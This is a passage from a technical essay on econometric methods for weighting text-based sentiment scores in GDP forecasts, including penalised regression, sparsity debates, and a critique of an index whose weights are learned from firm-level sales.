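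The method assumes that whatever makes the scores vary also moves the target. In the example, the first component is the sum of the revenue and hiring scores. It accounts for 65 percent of the total variance of the three scores but gives credit a weight of zero, although credit alone explains 9 percent of the variation in growth. Credit enters the index only if the researcher keeps a second component. As with equal weights, a subject that most of the questions cover will dominate the first component, however little it has to do with GDP.

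Partial least squares brings the target back in. A review of forecasting methods, *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025), describes the difference as one of aim: principal components maximise the variance they explain among the predictors, and partial least squares maximises the covariance with the target. The problem becomes

$$\max_{v}\ (v'S'y)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v'v = 1$$

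and the solution is simply proportional to $S'y$. Each score's weight is proportional to its own covariance with the target, with no adjustment for overlap. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. The forecaster builds the first factor from these weights, removes its contribution from both the target and the predictors, and repeats the procedure on what is left.

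Credit now gets a weight of 0.18 from the first component. However, the covariances contain noise from the outcomes, so partial least squares can overfit where principal components cannot. If the scores are uncorrelated, a single component reproduces the least-squares weights exactly, and 14 useless scores do as much damage as before. The method restrains the weights only when the scores are correlated, as most text scores are, and the amount of protection depends on how strongly they are correlated.

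Recent work on both methods focuses on weak factors, which affect only a few predictors or affect them only slightly. Principal components may miss such a factor because it adds little to the total variance. *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors* (2026) proposes screening the predictors by their relation to the outcome, then extracting factors from those that remain. Because screening uses the outcomes, a backtest has to repeat it in every estimation window to avoid using future outcomes.

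Factors can also make a large set of text scores easier to interpret. *Macroeconomic forecasting through news, emotions and narrative* (Tilly, Ebner and Livan, 2020) reduced more than 600 emotion scores from world news to a few groups and used them to forecast industrial production and consumer prices in ten countries. The forecasts were more accurate than three autoregressive benchmarks, and emotions associated with happiness and anger were the most predictive.

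### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

A penalty keeps every score in the regression but makes large weights costly. Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, penalises the squared weights:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(y_{t+h}-\beta's_t\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_k \beta_k^2, \qquad \hat\beta = \left(\tfrac{1}{T}S'S+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\tfrac{1}{T}S'y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the result is least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows all the weights approach zero. The scores need a common scale, because otherwise a score with small values would need a large weight, which would incur a large penalty.

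Ridge shrinks the estimates most in the directions in which the scores vary least. In a direction where the scores have variance $d$, it multiplies the least-squares estimate by $d/(d+\lambda)$. The sum of revenue and hiring, scaled to $v'v=1$, has a variance of 1.95, and their difference, scaled the same way, has a variance of 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.5$, as in the table, ridge keeps 80 percent of the estimate for the sum but only 9 percent for the difference. The two weights therefore move closer together, from 0.69 and −0.31 to 0.20 and 0.11.

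Ridge can improve forecasts substantially when an index has many scores. Suppose 14 uncorrelated scores have a true R-squared of 0.20. Least squares estimated on 72 quarters would then forecast only as well as the historical mean, while ridge with the best possible $\lambda$, about 0.8, would have an out-of-sample R-squared of about 0.11. But the best $\lambda$ depends on the true R-squared, which the forecaster doesn't know.

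Robert Tibshirani's lasso (1996) replaces the squares with absolute values:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(y_{t+h}-\beta's_t\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_k |\beta_k|$$

Penalizing the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares has a large effect on small weights. Under ridge, the penalty for adding a little more weight shrinks toward zero as the weight does, so the weight rarely becomes exactly zero. Under the lasso, that added penalty is the same at every size, and a score gets a weight of zero if it doesn't reduce the error enough to offset the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the lasso gives revenue a weight of 0.30 and hiring a weight of zero, because hiring explains little that revenue doesn't already explain.

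That choice can be close to arbitrary. If revenue and hiring are equally useful, a sample with correlations of 0.35 for revenue and 0.40 for hiring is just as likely as one with the values reversed. When hiring has the higher correlation, the lasso gives it a weight of 0.30 and revenue a weight of zero, while the two ridge weights, 0.20 and 0.11, simply swap. With independent, normally distributed quarters, this lasso would keep only revenue in roughly a third of 72-quarter samples, only hiring in another third, and both in the rest. A researcher with only one sample might well conclude that revenue expectations drive growth but hiring plans do not.

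The forecasts worsen much less than the interpretation does, because the two scores usually move together. When they diverge, as in the recession quarter, the lasso forecast does not reflect the larger fall in hiring.

The elastic net of Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie (2005) adds the two penalties together. In the table it uses half of each and gives hiring a weight of 0.06. It can still drop useless scores, but the ridge part makes it more likely to keep overlapping scores together. The forecaster must also choose a second number, the mix between the penalties.

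### Constraints and preset weights

A forecaster who knows the sign of each score's effect can impose it with non-negative least squares. The forecaster first reverses scores that should lower the forecast, such as layoffs, then minimises the usual sum of squared errors subject to $\beta_k \ge 0$. The method needs no penalty parameter. In the example, it sets the weight on hiring to zero and re-estimates the others at 0.40 and 0.30. With uncorrelated useless scores, about half of the least-squares weights would be negative, so the constraint removes roughly half of the estimation error.

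A non-negativity constraint fails when a score should have a negative weight. Suppose firms that expect higher revenue but plan no hiring are mostly raising prices. The difference between the revenue and hiring scores would then contain information about real growth, but an index with non-negative weights could not subtract one score from the other. If the researcher is wrong about the sign a score should have, the method will usually give that score zero weight, however useful it is.

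Another option is to shrink the weights towards a sensible starting point other than zero. Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Forward-Looking Core Inflation*, did this for the components of consumer prices. Their "assemblage regression" solves

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_t\left(\pi_{t+1:t+h}-w'\Pi_t\right)^2+\lambda\sum_k\left(w_k-w_k^{0}\right)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k\ge 0,\ \ \sum_k w_k=1$$

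where $\pi_{t+1:t+h}$ is average headline inflation over the next $h$ months, $\Pi_t$ holds current inflation in each component, and $w_k^{0}$ is the component's official weight in the price index. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the official weights, and a small one lets past forecasting performance decide. The resulting index put little weight on energy and food and much on services, health and housing. Its improvements came mostly after the start of the pandemic and were larger at 6 and 12 months ahead. A second version, which weights price changes by their rank each month instead of by product, forecast better still.

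The weights sum to one because the components and the target are both inflation rates. Text scores don't share a unit with GDP growth, so a text index also needs the constant and slope from the forecasting equation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues distinguish assembling the parts of something, as in the inflation problem, from averaging several noisy estimates of the same thing, as in forecast combination. A text index is closer to the first, because revenue, hiring and credit expectations are more like parts.

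With no official weights to start from, equal weights are the obvious choice. Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin (2019) proposed this for forecast surveys in *Machine learning for regularized survey forecast combination*. Their "egalitarian" versions of ridge and lasso replace the usual penalty on the weights with

$$\lambda\sum_k\left(w_k-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\sum_k\left|w_k-\tfrac{1}{K}\right|$$

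so that a strong penalty produces the simple average, the benchmark that estimated weights so often fail to beat. For scores, the starting point is the slope of the equal-weight index, 0.21 in the example. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights become 0.24, 0.15 and 0.27. This method protects against small samples, but not against a long list of irrelevant scores, because it pulls each of them towards a positive weight.

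Diebold and Shin's "partially egalitarian lasso" deals with that by dropping some forecasters and then shrinking the remaining weights towards equality. When they applied it to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the best solution in hindsight was to drop most forecasters and average the rest. They then built a simpler rule that averages a chosen subset without a penalty, and it beat the plain average and the median. The subset still has to be estimated, however, and a bad choice loses the diversity that makes averaging effective.

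A different kind of constraint helps when the index also uses past values of the scores. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026) forecasts US core inflation on the assumption that all the predictors reflect a single unobserved pressure on prices. It gives each predictor one weight and applies the same pattern of lag weights to all of them. With $n$ predictors and $F$ lags, this takes $1+n+F$ coefficients instead of $1+nF$. A standard inflation model with three predictors and eight quarterly lags needs 12 coefficients instead of 25. With 14 text scores and the same lags, it would need 23 instead of 113, and 72 quarters of data are too few to give 113 coefficients a unique least-squares solution.

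Bargman and colleagues ran the comparison on 3,968 randomly generated sets of predictors, with data from 1983 to early 2025, to avoid picking a specification that did well by luck. Their constrained indices reliably beat the unconstrained regressions at forecasting six to eight quarters ahead. The gains over models that used only past inflation were small. Restraining the weights removed much of the error from estimating them, but it could not make the predictors more informative. Using the same time pattern for every predictor could also make the forecasts worse if, say, hiring plans affected growth later than credit conditions did.

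### Choosing the penalty

Penalised methods reduce the problem of choosing many weights to choosing one or two penalty parameters, usually by cross-validation. The researcher splits the observations at random into, say, ten groups. For each candidate value of the penalty parameter $\lambda$, the researcher estimates the weights on nine groups and measures the error on the tenth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. The researcher then keeps the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest average error.

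Choosing the penalty by cross-validation with random splits works when the observations are independent, but monthly forecasts of growth over the next twelve months have overlapping outcomes. The outcome that starts in January and the one that starts in February share eleven months. When a random split holds out January, the estimation data will include December or February about 99 percent of the time. Text scores also change slowly, so neighbouring months have similar scores as well as similar outcomes. A model that has fitted the chance events of that year will therefore seem to predict the held-out month well, and cross-validation will tend to choose too weak a penalty.

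Serial dependence does not always cause this. Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo showed in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated. Forecasts over overlapping periods don't meet that condition, because the same surprises affect their errors and make them correlated.

One remedy, which Prabir Burman, Edmond Chow and Deborah Nolan proposed in 1994, is to drop the observations on both sides of the one held out. For twelve-month growth this means dropping eleven months on each side, which would leave only 37 months of a 60-month window for estimating the weights. Another remedy is to estimate on earlier data and test on later data. This is closer to the real forecasting task, but it leaves few test periods, and the chosen $\lambda$ may depend on whether they include a recession.

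An information criterion avoids splitting the data. Ardia, Bluteau and Boudt (2019), in *Questioning the news about economic growth*, found cross-validation unstable with their small samples and overlapping outcomes. They instead chose the penalties that minimised a version of the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{T\sigma^2}+\frac{\ln T}{T}\,\mathrm{df}$$

For the lasso, df is the number of non-zero weights. With 60 months, $\ln T/T$ is 0.068, so adding a series has to reduce the mean squared error by at least 6.8 percent of $\sigma^2$ to justify including it. Ardia and colleagues took $\sigma^2$ from the most flexible model they considered. If that model fits the window very closely, $\sigma^2$ is tiny, and even a series that barely reduces the error can be included.

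The criterion also treats 60 overlapping outcomes as 60 independent observations, although 60 months of twelve-month growth contain only about five separate years. With $T=5$, the hurdle would be 32 percent instead of 6.8 percent. This crude adjustment suggests that the standard formula is too lenient at long horizons. Ardia and colleagues tried two other variants of the criterion, but neither significantly improved the forecasts.

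### Do few scores matter, or many?

Ridge works best when many scores matter a little, and the lasso when a few matter a lot. In the earlier example of 14 uncorrelated scores with a joint true R-squared of 0.20, the best ridge has an out-of-sample R-squared of about 0.11, whether the 0.20 is spread over all 14 scores or comes from just one. If it all comes from one, a forecaster who knew which one could reach 0.19. The lasso is meant to select that score, but in a short sample it will sometimes select the wrong one.

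Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri examined how often a short list of predictors suits economic data in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). They used a Bayesian model in which each predictor has some probability of having a nonzero weight, and the nonzero weights come from a normal distribution. They estimated both the share of predictors that matter and the strength of the shrinkage from the data. A lasso user assumes from the start that many weights are zero, whereas estimates from this model can also give nearly every predictor a small weight.

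They applied it to six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics, including one for forecasting US industrial production. Only the dataset on abortion and crime clearly favoured a short list of predictors. In most of the others, the results were spread over many different models, often with many predictors. A clearer pattern of sparsity appeared only when the researchers strongly favoured very small models in advance. The lasso can create the illusion of sparsity with the revenue and hiring scores, because it keeps only one of them in most samples even when both matter equally.

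Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes disputed this in a 2021 reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*. They found that the answer depended on the distribution assumed for the non-zero weights. If the model can shrink a weight almost to zero, it can include a predictor while hardly using it, and counting included predictors then overstates how many matter.

Sparsity also depends on how the researcher defines the predictors. If growth depends equally on the revenue and hiring scores, both predictors matter. Replacing them with their average and the difference between them leaves only one that matters, the average, although the forecasts are identical. Michal Kolesár, Ulrich Müller and Sebastian Roelsgaard found in *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) that recodings of this kind, which leave least squares unchanged, could move sparse estimates by two standard errors or more.

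The scores in a text index depend on which questions the researcher asked, so there is little reason to expect most true weights to be exactly zero. This favours ridge or the elastic net as a default. A sparse index can still forecast well, because one score can substitute for closely related ones, but the scores it keeps are poor evidence about what drives the economy.

### Thousands of sentiment series in one regression

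Ardia and colleagues applied the penalised approach to far more text series than months. They collected 338,408 articles about the US economy published in major American newspapers between 1994 and 2016. Each article had at least 200 words and a major reference to one or more of 44 economic topics, from home prices to company earnings.

They scored every article with seven word lists, or lexicons, subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total number of words in the article. The lists ranged from 190 words to more than 23,000. A negation such as "not" reversed the sign of the next word on the list. They then averaged the scores for each topic by day and combined the last 180 days in 16 ways. One weighted all the days equally, and the others concentrated on particular parts of the period. Seven lexicons, 44 topics and 16 time weightings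 made 4,928 sentiment series.

Ardia and colleagues tested whether text improved forecasts of growth in US industrial production over the next one, three, six, nine or twelve months. Their benchmark model already contained past growth, 105 to 128 macroeconomic series, financial indicators and consumer surveys. The macroeconomic series came from historical data vintages, which kept later revisions out of most of the exercise. A second benchmark replaced the individual indicators with their principal components. They estimated every model by elastic net on the latest 60 months, trying 700 combinations of the two penalty parameters, and left only past growth unpenalised.

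The out-of-sample tests ran from January 2001 to December 2016, except those for the twelve-month horizon, which started in 2003. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points of growth over the whole horizon.

| Months ahead | Indicators | Indicators and text | Factors | Factors and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 4.86 | 3.93 | 5.01 | 3.14 |
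| 9 | 7.01 | 4.95 | 8.36 | 4.58 |
| 12 | 6.39 | 5.19 | 8.69 | 5.14 |

At nine months, adding text cut the error by 29 percent with individual indicators and by 45 percent with factors. At twelve months, the cuts were 19 and 41 percent. All four were statistically significant. Over the full sample, text brought no significant improvement at one, three or six months. Most of the large drop in the six-month error came from the 30 crisis months between July 2007 and December 2009, when text lowered the indicator model's error from 11.30 to 8.54. From 2010 onwards, text raised the six-month error from 1.72 to 2.26.

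The twelve-month results show the opposite pattern. Text helped before and after the crisis, but during it, adding text barely changed the error with indicators (from 10.43 to 10.14) and raised it with factors (from 9.42 to 10.12). Ardia and colleagues suggest that text does better at long horizons because changes in sentiment take time to affect spending and production. That is plausible, but the 168 monthly forecasts of twelve-month growth cover only about 14 separate years, and the study made dozens of these comparisons.

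The benchmarks also leave much room for improvement. After the crisis, the factor model without text had a twelve-month error of 9.81 points. Industrial production never changed by that much over any twelve months in those years, so predicting zero growth every time would have been more accurate. Adding text cut the error to 3.78, but some of that gain must come from correcting a badly unstable model. The 60-month windows probably contributed to the instability, since they still contained the crash for several years after 2009.

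Ardia and colleagues also compared their estimated weights with equal ones. They averaged over the lexicons, the topics or the time weightings, or over all of them at once, which left a single sentiment series. These are the errors when they added the text to the individual indicators:

| Months ahead | All series separate | Lexicons averaged | Topics averaged | Time weightings averaged | Everything averaged |
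|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 3.93 | 4.51 | 4.52 | 4.86 | 5.24 |
| 9 | 4.95 | 5.91 | 5.57 | 7.01 | 8.37 |
| 12 | 5.19 | 5.85 | 6.11 | 6.39 | 8.24 |

At one month, the single averaged series was the most accurate version. From six months on, keeping the series separate did better, and the choice of time weighting mattered most. When the time weightings were averaged, the errors matched those of the model without text to two decimals at every horizon, as would happen if the elastic net gave the averaged series no weight. It seems the useful information was in how sentiment had changed over the past 180 days, and averaging the time weightings removed most of it.

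In the last column, adding one averaged sentiment series raised the twelve-month error from 6.39 to 8.24. A single extra slope should not normally raise the error this much, which is another sign that the underlying model was fragile. The comparison therefore gives some support to estimated weights at long horizons, but it is weaker evidence against equal weights than the size of the gaps suggests.

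The weights shifted over time. Articles about output contributed most to the twelve-month forecasts before the crisis, articles about economic surveys during it, and articles about prices and interest rates afterwards. Each topic's contribution persisted for some time, which Ardia and colleagues read as a sign of stable information. The pattern could also reflect changes in the economy, or a penalised regression switching between overlapping series.

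Penalised regression on a very large set of text variables has done worse in other work. *Nowcasting GDP Growth by Reading Newspapers* (Bortoli, Combes and Renault, 2018) forecasts French GDP both with one aggregate media index and with a penalised regression on the frequencies of individual words and expressions. The regression was easier to set up but less accurate than the index.

Both studies predate the use of large language models for scoring. More recently, *Manufacturing Sentiment* compared word lists with deep learning on the written comments in a survey of US manufacturers. Fine-tuned deep learning models produced the best scores for forecasting output. Better scores raise the true R-squared an index can reach, so estimating the weights is more worthwhile, but they don't add observations to a 60-month window.

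## Learning the weights from firms and applying them to the national economy

Penalties and constraints make better use of 72 quarters of data but don't add observations, so Jha and colleagues turned to individual companies for more outcomes. They estimated the weights for fourteen scores by predicting company sales, then applied those weights to the national averages of the same scores. They call the resulting index the AI Weighted Score. Their tables mainly compare it with the AI Economy Score, which is the national average of answers to the single question about optimism on the US economy.

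### From company sales to fourteen weights

The other thirteen questions ask how managers expect things to change over the next quarter for the global economy, their industry's prospects, their own firm's prospects, earnings, revenue, investment, wages, employee numbers, demand, production, product prices, input prices and the cost of capital. The answers and their scoring are the same as for the economy question. For each quarter $t$, Jha and colleagues regress the sales of firm $i$ in all earlier quarters $q$ on the firm's scores from one quarter before:

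$$\text{Sales}_{i,q} = \sum_{k=1}^{14} \beta_{k,t}\, s_{k,i,q-1} + \varepsilon_{i,q}, \qquad q \le t-1$$

To get the weights for the first quarter of 2015, for example, they use sales up to the last quarter of 2014 and scores up to the third. All firms share the same fourteen weights. A quarter later the window is one quarter longer, and they estimate the weights again. The index applies the latest weights to the national scores:

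$$\text{AI Weighted Score}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{14} \beta_{k,t}\, s_{k,t}$$

where $s_{k,t}$ is the mean of score $k$ over all firms. These are the average weights over the sample:

| Score | Mean weight | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.110 | 21.9 |
| Wages | 0.087 | 17.4 |
| Global economy | 0.066 | 4.5 |
| Production | 0.064 | 17.2 |
| Employees | 0.057 | 10.7 |
| Input prices | 0.045 | 6.4 |
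| Product prices | 0.039 | 6.5 |
| Investment | 0.038 | 7.0 |
| US economy | 0.037 | 2.1 |
| Firm's prospects | 0.032 | 6.0 |
| Industry's prospects | 0.027 | 10.3 |
| Earnings | 0.023 | 4.2 |
| Demand | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Cost of capital | −0.005 | −0.3 |

In an invented example that leaves out the other eleven scores, the national scores for one quarter are 0.30 for revenue, 0.10 for wages and 0.25 for demand. The index is 0.110 × 0.30 + 0.087 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 0.25, or about 0.042. If revenue then falls to 0.20, wages to 0.08 and demand to 0.05, the index drops to 0.029. Most of the drop comes from revenue, even though demand fell twice as far, because demand's weight is only 0.002. Jha and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.185 for GDP growth one quarter ahead, so this drop lowers the forecast by about 0.24 percentage points.

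Managers' views on demand may still be informative despite their tiny weight, because their answers about demand probably overlap heavily with those about revenue.

The t-statistics also need careful interpretation because they measure how far the average weight is from zero relative to its variation over time. Each estimation window contains all the earlier ones, so the weights are almost bound to be stable, and even a small weight can have a large t-statistic. Industry prospects, for example, has one of the smallest weights but a t-statistic above 10.

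### GDP growth, horizon by horizon

The single score is the benchmark a weighted index has to beat. The slope of 0.625 given earlier comes from a regression without a credit spread, the extra yield investors demand on corporate bonds. Including the spread lowers the slope to 0.340, so a one-standard-deviation rise in the score goes with about 0.75 percentage points more growth instead of 1.4.

Adding the score to the spread and the other controls raises R-squared from 0.454 to 0.493. With 72 quarters and nine coefficients, that rise corresponds to an ordinary t-statistic of about 2.2, but Jha and colleagues report 3.18. Standard errors that allow for serial correlation or unequal variances can be larger or smaller than ordinary ones, but they are often too small in short samples.

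The next table compares the two indices, with t-statistics in brackets. All regressions include the credit spread, two interest-rate variables and four lags of GDP growth.

| Quarters ahead | Economy Score slope | R-squared | Observations | Weighted Score slope | R-squared | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 (3.2) | 0.493 | 72 | 0.185 (3.5) | 0.485 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.504 (3.0) | 0.522 | 71 | 0.297 (2.5) | 0.520 | 69 |
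| 3 | 0.414 (3.0) | 0.554 | 70 | 0.306 (3.0) | 0.580 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.219 (1.8) | 0.541 | 69 | 0.263 (2.7) | 0.587 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.178 (1.6) | 0.575 | 68 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 0.070 (0.6) | 0.601 | 67 | – | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | – | 0.238 (2.6) | 0.775 | 63 |
| 12 | – | – | – | 0.183 (2.9) | 0.795 | 59 |
| 13 | – | – | – | 0.282 (3.8) | 0.800 | 58 |
| 14 | – | – | – | 0.289 (3.3) | 0.791 | 57 |
| 15 | – | – | – | 0.142 (1.2) | 0.727 | 56 |
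| 16 | – | – | – | 0.113 (1.0) | 0.741 | 55 |

Jha and colleagues write that the weighted score beats the single one in economic significance, fit and persistence. It does fit better at three and four quarters, but at one and two quarters the single score fits as well or slightly better. The weighted score's sample also starts two quarters later, because the first weights need one quarter of scores and one of sales, and losing two quarters can easily move R-squared by 0.01. Running both indices on the same 70 quarters would show which fits better.

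Economic significance is harder to judge because the two slopes are in different units. Comparing them requires the standard deviation of the weighted score, which Jha and colleagues don't report.

The evidence for persistence is stronger, because the weighted score is still clearly significant at four quarters, where the single score is losing significance. The results at 12 to 14 quarters are less convincing. Much of the high R-squared there comes from the real federal funds rate, whose t-statistics are around −14 or −15, and there is no regression without the score for comparison, so it is unclear how much the score adds.

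The score's slope also jumps from 0.183 at 12 quarters to 0.282 at 13, although the two outcomes share all but one quarter of growth, and then halves between 14 and 15. Between 12 and 13 quarters, the coefficient on the funds rate shrinks by a factor of almost 100 while its t-statistic stays similar, so the rate apparently changed from a fraction to a percentage. That wouldn't change the score's slope, so the jump remains unexplained. Outcomes measured over this many quarters also overlap heavily, which makes the t-statistics less reliable.

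The comparison doesn't include an equal-weight index of the same fourteen scores, so nobody can tell whether the improvement at three and four quarters comes from the weights or just from asking more questions. I wouldn't expect a large gain from the weights. If the fourteen national scores had equal variances and were uncorrelated with one another, an index with the mean weights in the table would still have a correlation of 0.83 with the plain average. With pairwise correlations of 0.5, this would rise to 0.99. The real scores don't have equal variances, so these figures are only a guide.

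Jha and colleagues also compared the single score with the median GDP forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In regressions without the credit spread, R-squared was 0.448 with the score and 0.338 with the survey, and the survey's slope fell from 0.680 to 0.027 when both were included. The score had somewhat of an advantage because it uses calls from the whole quarter, while the survey closes around the middle. They didn't compare the weighted score with the survey.

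### Results for sectors

Applying the same weights to sector averages instead of national ones gives an index for each of 19 sectors. Jha and colleagues regressed each sector's real GDP growth on its own index, the national index and the usual controls. The sector index was significant at every horizon they report, with slopes of 0.246 at one quarter, 0.384 at four and 0.320 at sixteen.

Here the weighted scores fit better than the economy question alone at all seven horizons, though the gains are small. R-squared rises from 0.145 to 0.158 at one quarter, from 0.223 to 0.244 at four and from 0.450 to 0.456 at twelve. The regressions have between 930 and 1,203 observations, but these come from the same few dozen quarters, and the sectors share many of the same shocks.

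The national index was not significant at any horizon once the regression included the sector index. A nationwide rise in optimism still raises the forecasts because it also raises every sector's index, and at the one-quarter horizon the slopes on the two indexes add up to 0.283. But the weights seem most useful for telling sectors apart, which is close to how they were learned, by comparing firms.

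### What firm data adds

Jha and colleagues' other sales regressions use 82,163 firm-quarters, or about 1,140 firms per quarter. If those observations were independent, estimating fourteen weights from them would raise the squared error of a sales forecast by less than 0.02 percent, compared with 25 percent for a GDP forecast whose weights are estimated from 72 quarters.

The design has a second advantage, which doesn't require independence. It doesn't use GDP to choose the weights, so a chance pattern in GDP growth can't give the hiring score a large weight. The GDP regression estimates only one slope for the whole index, so a useless index would add little error to the forecasts. The drawback is that the weights are optimized for a target other than GDP.

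### When weights for firms suit the nation

If the relation between scores and sales is linear and has the same weights in every firm, averaging the sales equation over firms gives an equation for average sales with those same weights. The GDP regression has its own slope, so only the weights' proportions to one another need to be right.

Firms probably differ, however. Theil (1954), in *Linear aggregation of economic relations*, analysed what happens to a national regression when they do. With one score, and $S$ for its total over all firms, the national weight is

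$$\beta^{\text{nat}} = \sum_i \beta_i\,\frac{\operatorname{cov}(s_i, S)}{\operatorname{var}(S)}$$

The national weight on a score is a weighted average of the firms' weights, in which a firm counts for more if its score moves with the total. Suppose half the firms are cyclical, with a weight of 0.3, and half are steady, with a weight of 0.1. If the cyclical firms account for 80 percent of the movement in the total, the national weight is 0.26. A pooled regression on firms counts each group by the variance of its scores, so with equal variances it gives 0.20. If the pooled weight is off for the revenue score but not for the hiring score, the index will combine them in the wrong proportions. With several scores, the national weight on one can also depend on the firm-level weights of the others.

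Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, tested whether such differences matter in practice. Aggregation is harmless if all units have the same coefficients, or if each unit's share of the predictors stays stable over time. Using employment data for 40 British industries, they firmly rejected the hypothesis that aggregation is harmless. Even so, a single aggregate equation predicted total manufacturing employment marginally better than separate equations for 23 industries, although separate industry equations did much better for the whole economy.

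A more basic difficulty is that firms differ from one another for other reasons than those that move the whole economy. Split each firm's score into the national average for the quarter and the firm's distance from that average. With one score, the pooled regression estimates

$$\beta = \theta\,\beta_{\text{national}} + (1-\theta)\,\beta_{\text{between firms}}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from movements in the national average. Firms' scores for their own prospects have a standard deviation of 0.214. If their national average varies about as much as the economy score, with a standard deviation of 0.022, $\theta$ is only about 1 percent.

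A score for expected gains in market share could predict differences in sales between firms very well and the national total not at all, because one firm's gain is another's loss. Its weight would still be 99 percent of the between-firm value. Conversely, if borrowing costs rise for all firms together, they may matter a great deal for GDP but explain few differences between firms, so the regression would give them almost no weight. The estimated weight of −0.005 on the cost of capital is consistent with this explanation, but also with a score that contains no information.

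Stoker (1979), in *Statistical Aggregation Analysis*, derived the exact condition under which slopes from a single cross-section match the effects of national averages. The averages of the predictors must capture everything about the distribution of individuals that affects the average outcome. Even then, the slopes hold only for the prices and general economic conditions at the time of the cross-section, which separately affect everyone's outcomes. Stoker (1986), in *Aggregation, Efficiency, and Cross-Section Regression*, showed that instrumental variables can recover national effects from cross-sections more generally, but choosing the instruments requires knowing how the distribution changes over time.

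Relations in company data can change sign in the aggregate. Firms with high accruals, the part of earnings not yet received in cash, tend to have low later stock returns, but *Accruals and Aggregate Stock Market Returns* reports a strongly positive relation for the market as a whole. A firm's share price usually rises on good earnings news, but Kothari, Lewellen and Warner, in *Stock Returns, Aggregate Earnings Surprises, and Behavioral Finance*, found that US market returns were negatively correlated with aggregate earnings news. He and Hu (2014), in *Aggregate Earnings and Market Returns*, found a positive correlation in 28 other markets, so the reversal is not universal. It may also be more likely for stock returns than for GDP, because returns depend on discount rates as well as business conditions.

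### Why averages can predict better than firms

Aggregation can also improve a forecast. Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches asked in 1960 whether aggregation is "necessarily bad". *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) describes their two cases in which national relations explained more than the underlying firm-level or regional relations.

 The reason is what Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, call synchronization. If $N$ firms' scores have an average variance of $s^2$ and an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their total is

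$$N s^2\,[1+(N-1)\,r]$$

The same formula applies to the errors. Suppose a score explains 1 percent of the variation in sales at individual firms, and there are 2,000 firms. If the average correlation between firms is 0.05 for the scores and 0.001 for the errors, the national score explains 25 percent of the variation in average sales. It explains only 5 percent if the errors' correlation is 0.01, and 0.5 percent if it is 0.1, as it might be when a recession hits all firms at once. The index can therefore work well even if the score fits individual firms poorly, and a highly significant fit at the firm level is only weak evidence that it will.

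Noise in firms' scores, such as from a misread earnings call, largely cancels in the national average, but in the firm regression it pulls the score's weight towards zero. If half the variance of firms' hiring scores is noise, the revenue scores have none, and the two scores are uncorrelated, the regression gives hiring half the weight it should have in the national index.

In Jha and colleagues' sales regressions with one score at a time, a rise of 0.01 in the national economy score goes with 2.3 percent more sales growth at the average firm, while the same rise in a firm's score for its own prospects goes with about 0.25 percent. The two scores come from different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a small change in a national average can carry far more information than the same change at one firm.

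### Shocks that all firms share

The 82,163 firm-quarters contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would. Brent Moulton showed in 1986 how correlation within groups inflates the variance of a regression slope. With $n$ firms per quarter, the variance is multiplied by about $1+(n-1)\rho_s\rho_e$, where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_e$ are the correlations between firms in the same quarter for the score and the error. If both are 0.05, the factor is 3.8, and the sample is equivalent to about 21,000 independent observations. For a score that is nearly the same at every firm in a quarter, it would be equivalent to only about 1,400.

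That would still be plenty for fourteen weights. But common shocks can also change the weights. When oil prices collapse, for instance, energy companies that planned to produce more may sell less. Suppose the true weight on a production score is 0.10, and each quarter's weight differs from it because of that quarter's shock. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 and are independent from quarter to quarter, the average weight over $T$ quarters has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{T}$. After 70 quarters this is 0.012, and adding more firms doesn't reduce it.

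The early weights are the most prone to estimation error. For the first quarter of 2008, the regression had scores from only seven quarters, and the standard error in this example would be 0.038. All seven quarters came before the recession began, so the weights used at the start of the financial crisis were estimated without data from a downturn.

*Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks* (Andrews, 2005) shows that such shocks are harmless in some settings. In others, the t-statistic of a weight whose true value is zero grows without limit as the number of units rises, so a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2015) concludes that estimation under aggregate shocks needs both time-series and cross-sectional data. Jha and colleagues have both, but their time series covers the same short history that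 limits every other method.

### Company sales are not GDP

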